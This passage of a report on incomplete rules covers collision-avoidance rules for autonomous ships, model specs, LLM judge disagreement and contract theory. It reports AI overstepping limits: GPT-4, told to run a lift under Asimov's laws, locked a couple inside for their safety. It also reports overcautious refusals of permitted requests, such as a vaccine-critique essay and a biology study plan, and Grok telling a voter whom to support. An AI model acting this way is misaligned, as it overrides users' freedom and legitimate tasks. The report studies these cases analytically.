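| Same penalty, lawful actions only after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Lawful actions only, from the start | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

The penalty achieved little. The COLREGs were clear about what two ships should do and the penalised network broke them, so its collisions are not evidence of a gap in the rules. Restricting the network's actions after training prevented violations but nearly halved its success, probably because the restrictions led it into situations it had rarely met in training. Training with the restrictions from the start avoided most of that loss, although trips took about a fifth longer than with the penalty alone.

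"No violations" here means no violations of the formulas, which use the values 20 degrees and seven minutes. A court could still find that a ship that satisfied the formulas had turned too late. The guarantee also assumes that the ship measures the other ship's position and speed without error.

Dangerous encounters are so rare in recorded traffic that a network may never be trained on them. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) therefore used a program that searches for encounters in which the network breaks a rule. The program varies the movements of the other ship, which must obey the rules, until the network fails to give way properly, then adds that encounter to the training. The search has to avoid encounters in which no duty arises, because the network cannot break the rule there. Müller and colleagues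 found that this training made compliance more consistent. However, because the search tests the network against a formula for each rule, it cannot detect where the formula misstates the COLREGs.

Researchers are also using formal collision rules to monitor ships while they sail. *Staying on Spec* (2026) presents a monitor that allows for uncertainty about where the other vessel will go. It too treats each encounter as being between two vessels, because the COLREGs do.

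### A voluntary code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, describes it as non-mandatory and goal-based, meaning it sets safety aims and leaves much of the method open. According to The News International's *First global rulebook for autonomous ships to arrive on July 1* (2026), the code was due for publication on 1 July and covers remotely controlled and autonomous cargo ships, including liability for accidents and how to do the firefighting a crew would normally do. A binding version is planned by 2032.

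Autonomous ships still have to follow the COLREGs. A goal such as operating as safely as a crewed ship is similar to the "careful and competent" driver standard in British law, and does not specify how many minutes count as ample time. Until an authority publishes a number, each manufacturer has to choose its own. Two autonomous ships from different manufacturers could then meet while using different time limits for when the give-way ship is late.

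### How written principles train a language model

A model spec is a written document of principles and rules that a developer uses to shape and judge a language model's behaviour. Anthropic calls its own document a constitution. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, explain how such principles can enter training:

1. A model answers a request.
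2. A copy of the model criticises the answer in light of one principle, picked at random, and the model revises its answer. Developers train a new model on the revisions.
3. The new model produces pairs of answers, and a judge model picks the one that better follows a randomly chosen principle.
4. The developer trains the new model to produce answers that the judge would pick.

This is preference learning with a judge model in place of the human raters, so how the judge interprets a principle affects the training. It might apply "minimise harm" only to physical harm in one conversation and include hurt feelings in the next. The trained model would then receive inconsistent signals even though the principle stayed the same.

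### Testing a spec with 300,000 dilemmas

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, searched for requests that written principles do not settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to meet the board wants a paragraph stating, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs. Doing the task as asked conflicts with giving sound business advice.

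Zhang and colleagues analysed more than 300,000 of these scenarios and collected answers from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and the team measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. Their threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation if six answers scored 5 and the other six scored 2. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and the answers diverged widely across most of the models in more than 70,000.

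The team tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own spec, the only detailed one public at the time. Three judge models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read the whole spec and assessed whether each answer complied. In the table, an answer is flagged if most judges found it non-compliant or could not tell.

| Scenarios (1,000 of each) | No answer flagged | All five answers flagged |
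|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues are most interested in the last column. When five models give very different answers, at least one should be acceptable if the spec is clear. If the judges flag all five, the spec may contain incompatible requirements. In some cases, answering a risky question broke a safety rule, while refusing broke the instruction to "assume best intentions". The same kind of conflict arises when a car must either cross a solid line or obstruct the road.

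Some specs don't distinguish good answers from bad ones. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence from household items, every OpenAI model refused. Some then suggested legal ways to stay safe and others offered nothing, but all the answers passed under the spec. Whoever wrote the spec would presumably prefer the helpful refusals.

### What the judges' disagreement means

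The judges often disagreed with one another about 5,000 answers. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of them, OpenAI's o3 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Any two judges agreed about 72% of the time on average, which sounds high until chance is taken into account. Judges who flagged 40% of answers at random would agree on 0.4² + 0.6², or 52%, of them. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judges covered:

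kappa = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 0 is what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues call 0.42 moderate.

In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one that contained nothing false. o3 judged that this complied with the spec, but Claude 4 Sonnet considered the omission a breach of factual accuracy. Both judges understood the request and the answer, but the principle of being factual does not settle whether leaving out an important truth violates it, much as the word "vehicle" does not settle whether a toy car may enter the park. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and found that most came from different readings like these, not from oversights.

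The link between disagreement and a flawed text is much weaker for the headline figure of 70,000. Only five of the twelve models came from the company whose spec the team tested. Claude and Grok may answer differently because Anthropic and xAI want different behaviour, and both companies' instructions could be perfectly clear. There are other possible causes too:

- A separate safety filter may block an answer. Claude 4 Opus refused a request for a study plan in synthetic biology, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to such a filter.
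- A model may fail to follow a clear rule. Grok 4 told an undecided voter whom to vote for, and no reading of political neutrality allows that.
- The scoring model may misjudge an answer.
- The developer may have left a choice open on purpose, as the designers of some rulebooks do.

The scenarios were also designed to be difficult, so the figures do not show how often a spec fails in ordinary use. Agreement between models does not show that they follow the spec, either. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, but Zhang and colleagues read the spec as requiring them to present such a view on request. The disagreements are best used as a list of passages to examine, and someone still has to establish the cause of each disagreement.

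### Rewriting rules until readers agree

He and colleagues tested whether techniques from law could reduce this kind of disagreement. They turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into rules beginning "Your response must" and had five open-weight models judge whether real chatbot answers complied. In a first screening on 1,000 conversations, 20 of the 56 rules divided the judges in more than half of cases. A rule that the answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" divided them in more than 85% of cases.

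One remedy was to rewrite the rule, as a government agency does when it issues detailed regulations under a vague statute. He and colleagues prompted a single model to read each rule in twelve different ways, and measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the twelve readings find that an answer complies, the entropy is

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy is 0 when all twelve agree, 0.41 when one dissents, and 1 when they split evenly. Another model proposed new wordings and kept those that lowered the average entropy. Some versions of this method also penalised wordings that moved too far from the original text. The team applied it to the five rules with the most disagreement and tested the results on 5,000 new conversations.

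| Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
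| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These effects are large. For the rule on overall threats, the average fell from one dissenter per conversation to about one in every twelve conversations.

However, some of the gain may come from making the rules less demanding. Under the original rule, readers could disagree about whether a soup recipe has to condemn torture. The recipe clearly complies with the revised rule because it doesn't promote torture. Three of the five revisions replace a duty to do something with a duty to avoid something. A model can satisfy all three by staying silent, just as a car can obey every prohibition by staying in the garage. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues accept that a more consistent rule isn't necessarily closer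 to what its author intended.

Readings of the two rules about risks to humanity now almost always agree, although the new wording is hardly more precise than the old. All twelve readings came from the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the rules are clear than agreement among twelve independent readers would be.

The other remedy left the rules unchanged and instructed the judge models how to read them. He et al. adapted ten canons of interpretation, which are conventions courts use to read legal texts. One canon, for example, is not to add anything that a statute leaves out. They also added a "narrow" strategy, which keeps to the rule's text, and a "broad" one, which follows its purpose. They tested each on five rules, again with 5,000 conversations, using the five original judge models.

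Canons usually reduced disagreement, since it was highest or close to the highest for every rule when the models had no instruction, but they helped less reliably than rewriting did. Many canons worked for a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few worked for the one about humanity's benefit. Somebody also has to choose the canon, and that choice can change the verdict, because the narrow and broad strategies sometimes gave opposite results for the same answer. Without instruction, the models leaned towards broad readings on average, whereas the people in Struchiner and colleagues' experiments gave more weight to the text.

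### More than 300 lines on harassment

He and colleagues used fairly small models, but Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, found that newer models still disagreed when definitions were short. They work on AI security at Cisco, where software has to label conversations as harassment, hate speech or non-violent crime. Companies usually define such categories in a sentence or two.

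They replaced these definitions with much longer documents, which they also call constitutions. The one for harassment has over 300 lines, including required elements, steps for reaching a decision, worked examples and rulings on borderline cases. To improve a document, they have models from different companies label the same conversations. When the labels differ, a program finds the passage that caused the disagreement and drafts a correction, and a person decides whether to accept it.

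They tested the result on real chatbot conversations that had not been used in the drafting. Each conversation received one label for whether someone was trying to cause or obtain harm ("intent") and another for whether harmful material appeared ("content"). The table shows how often each model disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model and label | Short definition (per 1,000) | Long document (per 1,000) |
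|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, harassment, intent | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4, harassment, content | 47.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4, non-violent crime, content | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, hate speech, content | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, harassment, content | 66.2 | 6.8 |

The first row shows the largest improvement, a factor of 57. For hate speech, where a sentence already covers most cases, the improvement is well within the margin of error. The smallest model, Nano, often failed to follow clear instructions, matching harmful keywords and ignoring the exceptions that followed.

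People had more trouble with the long documents than the models did. On a separate set of 392 test prompts, three human annotators disagreed about the intent behind 30.1% in the non-violent crime category, while three leading models disagreed about 8.4%. Some annotators filed a case under only one category when several applied. Others flagged death threats that had no identifiable target, even though the document excludes them.

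Even so, the three leading models still disagreed 191 times on the real conversations. Berlin and Swanda examined a sample and found that most were genuinely ambiguous, with each model citing a different passage of the same document. In more than 30, users asked the model to play a character and directed that character at a real person. In more than 20, a rule about slurs conflicted with an exception for education. A person could settle these cases only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. The documents give a level of caution, such as "high" or "moderate", but the models applied the same level differently. The detailed rules that replaced a vague category were therefore still partly vague, because they relied on words such as "moderate".

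Models can agree almost all the time and still make many mistakes about the cases that matter. A series of corrections to the harassment document raised its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, from 0.47 to only 0.65 out of 1.

### Does a system that understands language need more rules?

Many of the machines in this report could not process language. A planner that treats a solid line as a boundary has no information about what the line is for, while a language model can explain why a driver would cross it to pass a broken-down van. But even a machine that understands language well may need more specification than an instruction to drive well or be helpful, because it may not work out what its owner meant.

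The argument is right about a large class of gaps. Engineers had to specify in a warehouse robot's software that walls don't move, but nobody has to specify it for a language model. A good reader would also avoid the programmers' mistake about fraud and student loans in Escher and colleagues' experiment. In these cases the author had an answer but did not write it down, and a reader who knows enough about the author and the world can often work it out.

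Other gaps exist because whoever gave the instruction never decided what they wanted. Suppose a shipping company instructs an autonomous ship to arrive by Friday and save fuel. If a storm blocks the direct route, the ship can safely infer that the company wants it to go round, since any manager would say so immediately. But if arriving an hour earlier would burn an extra tonne of fuel, the company may never have considered whether the hour is worth the fuel. If so, studying the instruction more closely would not help, because the company has no intention for the ship to discover.

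A practical way to distinguish the two cases is to ask the manager who wrote the rule. If the manager answers at once, and would have given the same answer last week, the matter was settled but unwritten. If the manager has to weigh it up, or two managers disagree, they are making the decision now. Cisco's researchers met the second case when they merged their public definition of harassment, their annotators' handbook and the instructions in their software, which contradicted one another about criticism of a public figure's work. A perfect reader could have pointed out the contradiction but could not have reported the company's view, because the company had none until it debated the question.

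A capable system might be able to predict what a rule's author would decide after thinking it over, which is a good substitute for asking when there is no time to ask and the stakes are low. But people's answers often depend on how the question is put, as they did when Struchiner and colleagues added a question about blame. A legislature also has hundreds of members, who may have voted for a vague phrase because they disagreed about the details. Predicting their joint decision means choosing whose views count and how to combine them.

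Understanding a rule also does not ensure that separate machines coordinate. Imagine two ships meeting head-on, each controlled by a system that fully understands the instruction "avoid a collision with good seamanship" but has no more specific rule. They pass safely if each turns to its own right or each turns to its own left, but may collide if one turns right and the other left. Either turn is reasonable by itself, but two systems choosing independently at random would make incompatible turns half the time. The COLREGs solve this by requiring both ships to turn right. With three ships there may be no such convention, and understanding the instruction better would not provide one.

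He and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4 understood its instructions and still did something alarming. They put it in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. A previous passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and an order to stay indoors. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. It released them later, when it judged that keeping them there was doing more harm than good. The laws do not specify how much freedom a person must give up to avoid a risk, so GPT-4 had to decide for itself, and it reached a different answer each time.

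Economists and lawyers have studied similar gaps in contracts. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield apply this work to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what the parties must do in every circumstance. Almost all contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee everything, writing more terms costs money, and some things are too hard for a court to verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a contract with a reward function, which also specifies only part of what its designer wants.

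Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly argue that contracts between people work despite their gaps because custom and law supply the missing terms. A worker whose contract mentions only carrying boxes will still walk round a vase in the way. If a contract to deliver goods gives no date, a court will usually require delivery within a reasonable time. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes has no such terms to fall back on unless somebody builds them in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research into machines that can use custom and law as people do.

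Language models have made real progress on this since 2018 because their training data contain much custom and law. A model that knows the usual implied terms should handle the vase example. That knowledge helps less with a new question that neither custom nor a court has settled. When a court fills a gap in a contract, the parties can read its reasons and appeal, and later courts can follow the decision. He and colleagues observe that the training of language models has no comparable safeguards, so a judge model can interpret a principle differently from one day to the next without anybody noticing.

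The economics of incomplete contracts also deals with questions that no implied term covers. A central idea is that it matters who has the right to decide them. For a machine that someone owns, this would normally be the owner. The shipping company that owns the autonomous ship could reasonably claim the right to decide how much extra fuel to burn to save an hour. It has a much weaker claim to decide how close its ship may come to another ship before turning, because the other crew shares the risk.
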